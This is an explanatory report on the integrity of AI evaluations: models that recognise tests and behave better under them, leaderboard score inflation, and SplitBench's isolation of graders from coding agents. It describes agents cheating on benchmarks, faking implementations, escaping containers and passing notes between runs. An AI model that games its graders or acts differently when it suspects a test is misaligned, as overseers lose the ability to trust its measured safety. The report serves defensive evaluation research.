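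A model's remarks about being tested are an unreliable measure of whether it can recognise a test. If a model writes "this may be a test" in 30% of tests but also in 25% of real tasks, most of those remarks reflect a general tendency to suspect testing. Evaluators need both figures to judge whether the model can tell tests from real tasks. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a company that trains its model to stop making such remarks could remove the evidence of recognition without changing the model's ability to recognise tests.

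Recognising a test does no harm unless it changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic tested whether it did so in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening internal activity patterns associated with suspecting a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the company's tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour had depended on the suspicion. This is better evidence than comparing transcripts in which the model did and did not mention a test, because those transcripts may also differ in how tempting the task was. But weakening the patterns might have disrupted something else the model needs to behave well.

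Test results can be very misleading even when a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1%. If its successor breaks the rule under the same conditions and at the same rate but recognises 98% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.1%. The company could mistake this for a tenfold improvement in safety, when the new model has only become better at spotting tests.

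The most direct equivalent of the West Virginia method is to compare the same version of a model in tests and in real use. If an agent deletes files without permission in one of 1,000 tests but in 20 of 1,000 real tasks, it may be behaving differently when tested, or real users may be giving it vaguer instructions or harder tasks. To narrow the possibilities, evaluators could replay a sample of real tasks as tests, with private information removed. If the rate stays near 20 in 1,000, the original tests were too easy or too artificial. If it falls towards one in 1,000, the model may be detecting that even the replayed tasks are tests.

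Outside evaluators of AI models have a harder job than the West Virginia engineers did. Volkswagen's software had to recognise a test from the car's own readings, and the company could not know that researchers had attached instruments to a particular car. An AI company usually runs the model on its own computers and can see which account sent each request, so it could in principle give a known evaluator extra safeguards or a different version of the model. An evaluator who uses ordinary accounts under other names would be harder to single out, but would see only a small part of what the model does for other customers. The company has far more records of real use, but privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit who else can read them. Assessors who work inside the company may be able to see some of these records.

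### A programmed response and a learned one

The comparison is weakest on how the behaviour came about. People at Volkswagen decided to cheat, wrote the software and hid it from regulators, whereas a model may learn to treat tests differently without anybody intending it. During training, developers reward a model for good results on large numbers of artificial tasks. If graders catch rule-breaking only in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to follow the rules only in those situations.

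When an AI model behaves differently under test, the cause is harder to find than it was in Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's software contained instructions that compared sensor readings with the published emissions test, and an engineer with access to the code could explain what they were for. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and a rule about tests may not correspond to any particular group of them. Researchers can find patterns associated with a model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, but they cannot yet be sure of finding them all.

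A developer's intent is a poor guide to the danger. A model that recognises safety tests gives the evaluator an equally misleading score whether the company programmed it to do so or it learned to by accident, though a prosecutor might reasonably treat deliberate programming more harshly. The European Union's approach to cars avoids part of this problem, because a car that pollutes too much in the road test fails whatever the reason. A rule for AI could likewise limit the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, without requiring anyone to prove an intention to deceive.

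Volkswagen's software always made the car look cleaner, but a model's learned response to signs of a test could make it look either safer or more dangerous. The model might behave more carefully, or it might take more risks because nobody would be hurt in a test. For example, an agent might delete a database that it classifies as fake, even if it would never delete a real one. The test would then exaggerate the danger, and making the test more realistic would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour.

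Repair is also harder for an AI model than for a car. Volkswagen and European governments recalled 8.5 million cars in the European Union, and the company had repaired about 80% of its affected cars there by July 2018, according to Ježek Brecelj and colleagues. Engineers knew which software to replace, but an AI company would have to retrain its model. If it used the same recognisable tests in retraining, the model could just learn to do better on those tests. The company would need to keep some realistic tests out of training and use them only to check the result.

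## Repeated private testing on an AI leaderboard

A company can learn a test's answers from its scores, even if it keeps the test out of its training data. Suppose an evaluator hides the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions but tells the company exactly how many it got right. The company changes its first answer and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. The company can work out the whole answer key in about 1,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time.

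*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, describes a way to inflate a score with fewer submissions than there are questions. An entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above half, and combines them by majority vote on each question. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 sets of guesses should be enough for a score of about 61%. On new questions, the combined answers would be right only half the time.

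Developers rarely attack a test this deliberately. But a team that tries many changes and keeps whichever ones raise its score does something similar, because some of those changes will help only on the questions in that test.

### Publishing the luckiest version

A company can also gain without learning anything from its scores, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose a version would answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and the test contains 1,000 of them. Its score will vary with which questions happen to be in the test:

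standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points

A single version will on average score 70%. If the company tests several equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be too high by these amounts:

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 27 | 2.9 points |
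| 100 | 3.6 points |

With 27 versions, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by about two standard errors, so the company would publish roughly 73% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%. The published score would be too high even though no version cheated and the evaluator graded every answer correctly.

In practice the versions usually answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the gain from choosing the best one is smaller. An unusually easy set of questions raises every version's score without affecting which one comes first. If the correlation between the errors is 0.75, the excess from choosing the best of 27 falls by half, to about 1.45 points.

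Some versions may also really be better than others. If their true accuracies vary as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will on average be about 4.1 points above the typical one, and about half of that lead will be real improvement. The company can find out how much is real by testing the chosen version again on new questions, where only the real improvement should remain.

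### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

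In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 243 models and about two million of these contests. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions under false names and publish only the score they liked best. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the authors work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

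Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's systems could handle, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear on this point and that a small laboratory might not have known it could ask.

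### How much private testing raised the scores

The two sides' estimates of the advantage differ widely. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their main text. Arena objected that the simulation's result depended on the assumed difference between versions. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

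Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly attributed the difference to statistical noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company exploits this noise when it publishes only the best of several scores. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best score among 27 identical copies would on average be a little over 20 points too high.

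Arena's estimate is lower in large part because more votes reduce the noise, and the simulated gains are higher in large part because the versions differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena argues that finding the better version is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference. But if the higher-scoring version has learned what Arena's visitors like, it may be better only on Arena.

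Arena's strongest argument is that voting continues after a model's release, so the effect of luck shrinks. If a score combines 3,000 votes collected before the company chose a version with 3,000 collected afterwards, the inflation falls by half. By then, the company may have already advertised the higher score at launch. Leaving out the earlier votes would remove the inflation at once.

Fresh votes also help only if they are for the version customers can get. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version tuned to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and they added the version the public could download to the leaderboard.

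### Who sees the prompts

Companies that run their own models for Arena receive every prompt that visitors send to those models. Testing more versions therefore gives a company more of the test material, as well as more chances of getting a high score by luck. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while models with publicly available weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) received 29.7%, and fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, received 8.9%.

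Arena objected that the share for open models was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because adding the two kinds of open model together gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To find out whether Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. An AI judge then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most.

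Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts graded by an AI judge differs from live voting. This is a good reason not to apply the doubling to the public leaderboard. Some advantage there still seems likely, because prompts often recur. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow a company to test several unreleased versions at once, with no fixed limit, and to receive the results privately. The company can withdraw a version before that version has enough votes for a stable score. But once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

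A model tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" label until it receives enough new votes. Under the rules that LMArena, as the site was then called, published in May 2025, a model needed a label only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A company that wants a score to appear before its model is public must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

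Arena has also begun to list the models it retires, as Singh and colleagues recommended. It has not adopted their proposals to publish the score of every private version or to set a strict limit on how many a company can test, such as three at a time. Publishing every score would let readers correct for selection themselves. If they saw that a company had tested 27 versions with similar scores, they would know to discount the best one.

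Arena also has more money at stake than it did as an academic project. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. If the companies on the leaderboard are its main customers, Arena has a motive to keep its rules convenient for them, much like an auditor who fears losing a client. This motive is not evidence of favouritism, and the rules have become somewhat stricter since 2025.

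### Revealing less with each score

An evaluator can also let companies test repeatedly but tell them less each time. The Ladder, the scoring rule that gives Blum and Hardt's paper its title, works in three steps:

1. The evaluator scores a new submission on the hidden test and compares the result with the entrant's best published score.
2. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
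3. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old score.

Suppose the margin is one point and the entrant's published score is 70%. If the next submission scores 70.6%, the entrant sees 70% again and cannot tell whether the submission did slightly better or much worse. If it scores 71.4%, the entrant sees 71%, and the following submission must beat 72%. Changing one answer at a time no longer reveals anything, because a single answer cannot move the score by a whole point. Random guessing also stops working after a while, because each lucky gain makes the next one harder.

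Blum and Hardt compared the worst errors that an entrant could cause under exact scoring and under the Ladder. For k submissions on a test of n questions, and leaving out constant factors, these grow as follows:

exact scores: √(k / n)

the Ladder: at most (log k / n)^(1/3)

Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but the second by only about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also described a version that sets the margin automatically, using how much two submissions differ from question to question. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The ranking hardly changed, so honest entrants would have lost little.

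The Ladder does not correct for luck when a company publishes the best of 27 versions. A version that scores 2.9 points too high by chance will easily clear a one-point margin. Blum and Hardt proved that, with k versions and n questions, no scoring rule can reliably keep the error below about √(log k / n), even if the entrant fixes all its versions in advance. Only more questions or a fresh test of the chosen version will reduce that error.

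*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant uses several accounts, the amount of test data needed to control the error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator using the Ladder should therefore keep a single best score for each company. If the evaluator kept a separate best score for each of a company's 27 private versions, the company could compare them freely.

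Dwork and colleagues proposed a different method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It uses two sets of questions, one that the developer can study and one that stays hidden (the holdout). For each submission, the evaluator compares the scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the evaluator reports the one on the open set, which the developer could have calculated. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator reports the score on the hidden set with a small random amount added, and counts that report toward a fixed limit. When the limit is reached, the evaluator stops reporting scores.

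For example, the evaluator would report 90% for a model that scores 90% on the open questions and 89.5% on the hidden ones. For a model that scores 90% and 84%, it might report 83.6%. The developer would learn that the model had adapted too closely to the open questions, but the random amount would mask the effect of any single hidden answer. The evaluator also adds some randomness to the threshold so that a developer cannot locate it exactly by making tiny changes.

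The protection is limited. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a similar method, notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size. Testing AI models adds a further difficulty, because a company that runs its own model receives the questions no matter what the evaluator does to the scores.

### Why earlier studies found little overfitting

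Overfitting means adapting so closely to particular questions that performance on new ones suffers. In theory, repeated testing can cause a lot of it, but studies of tests from before large language models found surprisingly little. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet ones. But models that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones, and the best models tended to lose the least. If repeated use of the old tests had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

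In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on more than 100 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data. At the end, Kaggle ranks them on another part, for which they have seen no scores. The two sets of scores mostly agreed. Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing in their photo competition and suggested a reason. If entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder.

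These results are a good reason not to assume that every reused test is worthless. They apply less well to today's language models, mainly because of how those models are trained. An image classifier in 2019 usually trained on a fixed set of photographs, separate from the test, so its developers could learn about the hidden answers only from their scores. A language model trains on text from the internet, which may include a published test and its answers. It can then memorise the answers without its developer submitting anything, and neither the Ladder nor added noise will prevent this.

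Companies can also write new training examples that resemble the test, or use test prompts to decide what kinds of training data to include. A search for exact copies of the questions would miss both. These practices may have an effect similar to that in the ArenaHard experiment, where training on similar material greatly raised one score without improving the other.

### A maths test that OpenAI paid for

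In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The problems were meant to stay off the internet so that they would not end up in AI training data. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else or to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI announced the partnership in December, around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model, but did not explain OpenAI's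 ownership and access until later.

In its defence, Epoch AI said that a test of this quality is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

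Outsiders could not check that promise. Even a company that never trains on a test can use it to choose between versions of its model, which brings back the selection problem. Competitors could not do the same because they did not have the test questions. OpenAI had also run the first tests itself, and reported that o3 solved about 25% of the questions. When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released, the model solved about 10%. This gap is not good evidence of cheating, since OpenAI may have used more computing power and the two tests used different sets of questions.

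The withheld solutions provide a better check. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the first three levels of difficulty (Tiers 1–3), and to 28 of the 48 in the hardest, Tier 4. The results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where it did not |
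|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the first column of results. They did much worse on those problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on them in Tiers 1–3, but with only 53 withheld solutions, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The results therefore show no sign of large-scale memorisation, but they cannot rule out a small advantage, partly because the withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier.

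The withheld set is also less secret than it sounds. OpenAI has the text of all the problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve the ones it has no solutions for. It did not receive the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems in advance, but Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on them by hand through the ChatGPT website, which sent the problems to OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes a major revision in June 2026. The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the collection. Some of those errors could help detect leaks, because a model that solves a problem without access to the answer key is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer as the key. A model that often gives the key's wrong answers probably had access to the key.

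Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* explains that companies can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and that Epoch AI promises to offer non-exclusive access to everyone on the same terms. There is no answer key to leak, and a correct solution is valuable even if a company needed thousands of attempts to find it. But a success rate would mean little unless the company also said how many attempts it had made.

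## SplitBench and the grading of coding agents

Hiding a test's answers from a company does not stop the company's agent from interfering with the grading. A grader can mark the answer to a maths problem by reading it, but usually has to run a program to find out whether it works. A running program can open files, change them and start other programs. If it runs alongside the tests, it may be able to read the expected answers or alter the result, even after the agent that wrote it has stopped working. An auditor reading an invoice does not face this risk, because the invoice cannot change the auditor's notes.

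Houlamy and colleagues report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) that an automated auditor called BenchJack got almost full marks on nine of ten widely used agent benchmarks without completing the tasks.

Agents also cheat when nobody asks them to. For *BenchShield* (2026), Zheng, Di and colleagues had people label 456 records of agents' work, chosen from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. They found cheating in 314 (69%). The collection includes deliberately provoked cheating, so this is not the rate in ordinary runs. The median first attempt to cheat came about 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work.

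### Six weaknesses and four goals

Houlamy and colleagues sort the known weaknesses in the grading of coding agents into six kinds. Their grading system, SplitBench, has four goals that address them:

| Weakness | Goal |
|---|---|
| The agent obtains the expected answers or the hidden tests | Mutual isolation |
| The agent changes the tests, or tools that the tests rely on | Mutual isolation |
| The grader accepts a report of success without checking it | Verdict integrity |
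| The program's output disrupts the software that reads it | Verdict integrity |
| One test leaves something behind that affects the next | Test case isolation |
| The agent uses the network for something the task does not need | Access control |

Mutual isolation means the agent and the grader run in separate environments, and only the agent's finished work passes between them. Verdict integrity means only the grader can decide whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code has taken over the environment where the tests run. Most of this is separation of control, though hiding the answers from the agent is separation of knowledge.

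### Running the work in one place and judging it in another

One of the tasks comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering jobs. The agent must extend the interpreter that runs code in ABS, a small scripting language, so that it can pick out letters at regular intervals. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second letter and must give "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file contains both the expression and the answer "ace", and the test runs in the same environment as the agent's code.

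SplitBench grades the task in six steps:

1. The agent works in its own environment with the task's public files. It can try out expressions in the interpreter, but these trials do not count towards the verdict.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench shuts down that environment and collects the files the agent changed. It looks only in the folders meant for the agent's work and leaves out test files.
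3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there.
4. It sends in the expressions from the tests, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected answers. A small program called an adapter runs them through the interpreter and returns the results.
5. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and is not too large.
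6. A trusted program called the Oracle, which has held the expected answers outside both environments all along, compares them with the results and decides whether the attempt passes.

SplitBench assumes that the agent's code controls everything in the second environment, including the adapter. The code can therefore return any value, but a false report that every test passed would fail because the Oracle checks for "ace". To pass, the code must return the right values for unseen expressions, which generally requires building the feature if the tests are thorough.

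The same design would stop two of the ways to cheat on the calendar task described at the start. Changing the expected answer for 1900 would have no effect, because SplitBench would not carry over the agent's test file. An agent that did not know which years the test covered would not know which exceptions to write.

Separating the agent from the tests is not enough if the answers stay with the tests. Houlamy and colleagues cite work by Zeng and others, who moved the grading program into a separate, clean environment and repeatedly strengthened it. The agent's code still ran in the place that produced the verdict, and their strongest attacker, which could read the grading program, succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

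### What stays secret and what users must trust

Only the hidden data and a random seed have to stay secret in SplitBench. The grading code can be public. The person running the evaluation chooses the seed, a number that determines the inputs in tests that use random ones, so an agent that has read all the grading code still cannot predict them. Company auditing similarly uses published standards and secret samples.

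SplitBench also requires users to trust its components, the people who wrote the benchmark's tests, and the containers that keep its environments apart. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation used a known Linux flaw to escape their container and take control of the machine running it. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that such an escape would defeat every barrier in SplitBench, which uses the same kind of container.

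The design protects a verdict from interference by the agent, but not by the company that built it. If that company runs the evaluation, it holds the answers, chooses the seed and receives the results. An outside evaluator would have to run SplitBench to take that control away from the company.

### Whether ordinary grading still works

A grader needs to accept honest work as well as resist cheating. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (which tests command-line work), and succeeded with 180. One AI agent rewrote each task's grading and a second, the reviewer, looked for ways to break it. They repeated this until the reviewer approved the result. The reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including a security problem in 67.

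Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol then attempted the converted tasks, and both the original grader and SplitBench graded the files they left. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had wrongly counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve others, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last involved a program that behaved inconsistently.

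The 98.7% agreement rate excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of a mistake in two of the conversions. Counting these as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%. Agents also passed about the same number of tasks under both systems. In two rounds with each, Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks with the original graders, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench.

### Attempts to manipulate the verdict

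During the conversions, the agents also prepared 429 manipulations of the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected every manipulation prepared for it, so SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it seems. The 230 acceptances are better evidence about the original graders, although Terminal-Bench has since released four newer versions, and the latest has a stronger grader.

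A harder test used an attacker that could adapt. Houlamy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each task without solving it. In one attempt per task it had only a description of SplitBench. In another it also had the grading code, but not the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The rest ended as follows:

| Result | With a description only | With the grading code |
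|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only published answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's instructions ruled out escaping from the container or attacking the components that control network access, because otherwise the model's safeguards would have stopped it. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed those parts separately. The last row is therefore good evidence about how SplitBench handles results, but it does not show that nobody could escape the container.

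Opus 5.5 also handled the conversion and the review, so the three roles may share blind spots. But the attacker did expose two mistakes that the reviewer had missed, including a comment in the grading code that revealed the expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion if nobody runs a similar attack on it.

The three faked implementations resemble Volkswagen's software. In one, the agent's code left in place the fault it was supposed to fix, replaced part of the adapter, and reported the behaviour that a fixed program would have shown. Like the carmaker, the attacker knew in detail how the test would run. Keeping the adapter private would make it harder to recognise, but Houlamy and colleagues do not think this would solve the problem, because the Oracle checks only the results and not how the code produced them.

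### When the test itself is wrong

Weak tests account for 47 of the attacker's 64 passes, across 34 tasks. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens (word fragments) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The original test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. In another task, the agent must write a program that limits its memory use, but the test relies partly on what the program prints about itself.

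SplitBench accepted this work because it deliberately keeps each benchmark's original tests. Isolating the grader can guarantee that the verdict follows from the test, but a fault that the test doesn't check for will still go unreported. In DeAngelo's terms, isolation protects a failing verdict once a test has found a fault, and hiding the answers improves the chance of finding one.

Zheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method. They worked out how much of the recorded cheating each of six isolation measures would have prevented on its own. Running the tests in a separate environment would have prevented the most. For four of the seven kinds of protection they consider, it would have closed the routes to cheating in 82–95% of the tasks where agents had found one. Giving the agent an account with fewer privileges would have closed about half the routes for two kinds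 of protection. Blocking network access would have had very little effect, because most of the cheating took place inside the agent's own environment.

None of the six measures helped when a grader treated a crash as a pass, or when a test did not measure what it was meant to. SplitBench handles crashes with a rule that the agent's program fails if it crashes or runs out of time. No similar rule exists for a test that measures the wrong thing.

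Weak tests inflate scores even when no agent is trying to cheat. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from SWE-bench, in which a curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so an incorrect repair passed.

Nobody knows how common such errors are, and the estimates have grown. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected with the help of 93 experienced engineers. *UTBoost* (2025) still found 26 tasks in it with inadequate tests, and *Establishing Best Practices* estimated that such tasks inflated scores by 2.3%. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests and applied them to 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. These figures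 measure different things, but the estimates grew because researchers became better at finding what the tests missed, not because the tests became worse.

Making tests stricter can also cause correct solutions to fail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for tests that demand one particular solution when the instructions allow others. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. After an AI model loosened the tests on the flagged tasks, 61% of the solutions that had failed only because of those tests passed. Some of those solutions may still be wrong, because a loosened test can also pass incorrect solutions. Anyone who repairs a test therefore has to try it on both correct and incorrect solutions, including correct ones that differ from the original author's.

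### What other benchmarks keep apart

Other benchmarks from 2026 separate the agent from the grading less completely, partly because they grade different kinds of work. *WorkWorlds*, the simulated company, mostly grades written documents, so what a submitted program might do is rarely a problem. The main risk is that grading material could end up among the hundreds of files an agent can read. The developers tested their checks by planting four errors, including a renamed grading file, and the checks caught all four before any agent started work.

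The checks also found one file on both sides, a company procedure that the employee was supposed to see and the grader also used, so it was not a leak. Comparing files can show that two are identical, but a person still has to decide whether that matters. The comparison would also miss a document that gave away the same answer in different words.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) faced a harder problem in *ArchEval v0.5* because their agents design parts of computers, such as rules for managing memory, and need simulators to measure how well the designs work. The official simulator runs in a separate environment where the agents cannot change the workload, the scoring or the design they have to beat. But the agents can learn a lot from the measurements they receive, so the researchers tested three levels of support.

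With full support, the agent can submit repeatedly and see each result. At the middle level it gets the simulator's code and can run experiments of its own, but its first valid official result is final. At the lowest level it has no simulator and must predict how well its design will work. The table gives average performance relative to an existing design, where 1.00 means equally good:

| Agent | Repeated official results | Simulator code, one valid official result | No simulator |
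|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

These results come from single runs, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested, but the differences are large. Gemma's designs were 75% better than the existing ones when it received repeated feedback and 28% worse when it had no simulator. A score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how much feedback the agent received. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with one official result than with many, perhaps because they could run their own experiments.

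Using feedback from a simulator is legitimate, since human designers do it too. But the official score comes from the same workload as the feedback, so a design may suit that workload and do worse on others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that isolation cannot prevent this. Isolation also cannot stop an agent from submitting the example it was given, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in two of six programming tasks at the lowest level of support.

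*Continual Learning Exam* reveals much less. An agent must satisfy every item on a hidden checklist, which averages about 27 items. In one version of the exam, an agent that fails learns the broad category of the problem, but not which item it missed or the correct answer, and then gets one more attempt. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the second attempt raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 27% to 40%.

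The exam cannot show how much of this gain came from the hint and how much from the second attempt, because agents in the other version had neither. A third version, with a second attempt but no hint, would isolate the hint's effect.

SplitBench withholds results from the agent and reports them only to whoever runs the evaluation. This prevents an agent from learning the answers during a run, but a company that sees scores from many runs could still learn from them, as on a leaderboard.

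### When one run affects the next

Information can also pass between runs that are supposed to be separate. If a successful first run leaves its solution where later runs can copy it, the chance that an agent with a 75% success rate passes all three of its trials rises from 42% to 75%. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that one agent in its cybersecurity tests left instructions and files that later runs found and used.

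Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) tested how this could distort scores in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* by replaying fixed sequences of actions in which an agent asked a service to change a record. In 150 trials, the change took effect a fraction of a second after the request. An evaluator who scored the result immediately would have marked all 150 as failures, although every change eventually succeeded. When two runs shared the service, the delayed change also altered the second run's score. Giving each run its own storage prevented this, as did waiting for the change to finish before resetting the service.

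The researchers chose the delays themselves, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. They also read the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. For eight, the documentation clearly explained how the environment was reset or why it was kept, but for none did it fully explain what happens to operations still running when the agent stops. The benchmarks may have safeguards that their documentation omits.

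SplitBench shuts down the agent's environment before grading and runs each test or group of tests in a fresh environment that it then destroys. It cannot control what an agent does on a website or service that the task allows. In OpenAI's evaluations, agents used a permitted software server to pass notes between runs. A list of approved addresses would not have prevented this.

### Tasks that do not fit

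Converting the 180 tasks would have cost about $3,000 at public prices, with a median of about $10 per task, and grading them this way hardly slowed the agents down. A bigger drawback is that some tasks do not fit. Of the 22 that Houlamy and colleagues could not convert, 14 conflicted with SplitBench's design. Some required a service that keeps running, which SplitBench cannot collect as a set of files. Others set a speed target, which SplitBench cannot check because the agent's code controls the environment where the timing would run.

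Twenty-one of the 22 lost tasks came from Terminal-Bench, almost a quarter of its total. The converted version therefore measures a narrower range of skills, and its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the full set.

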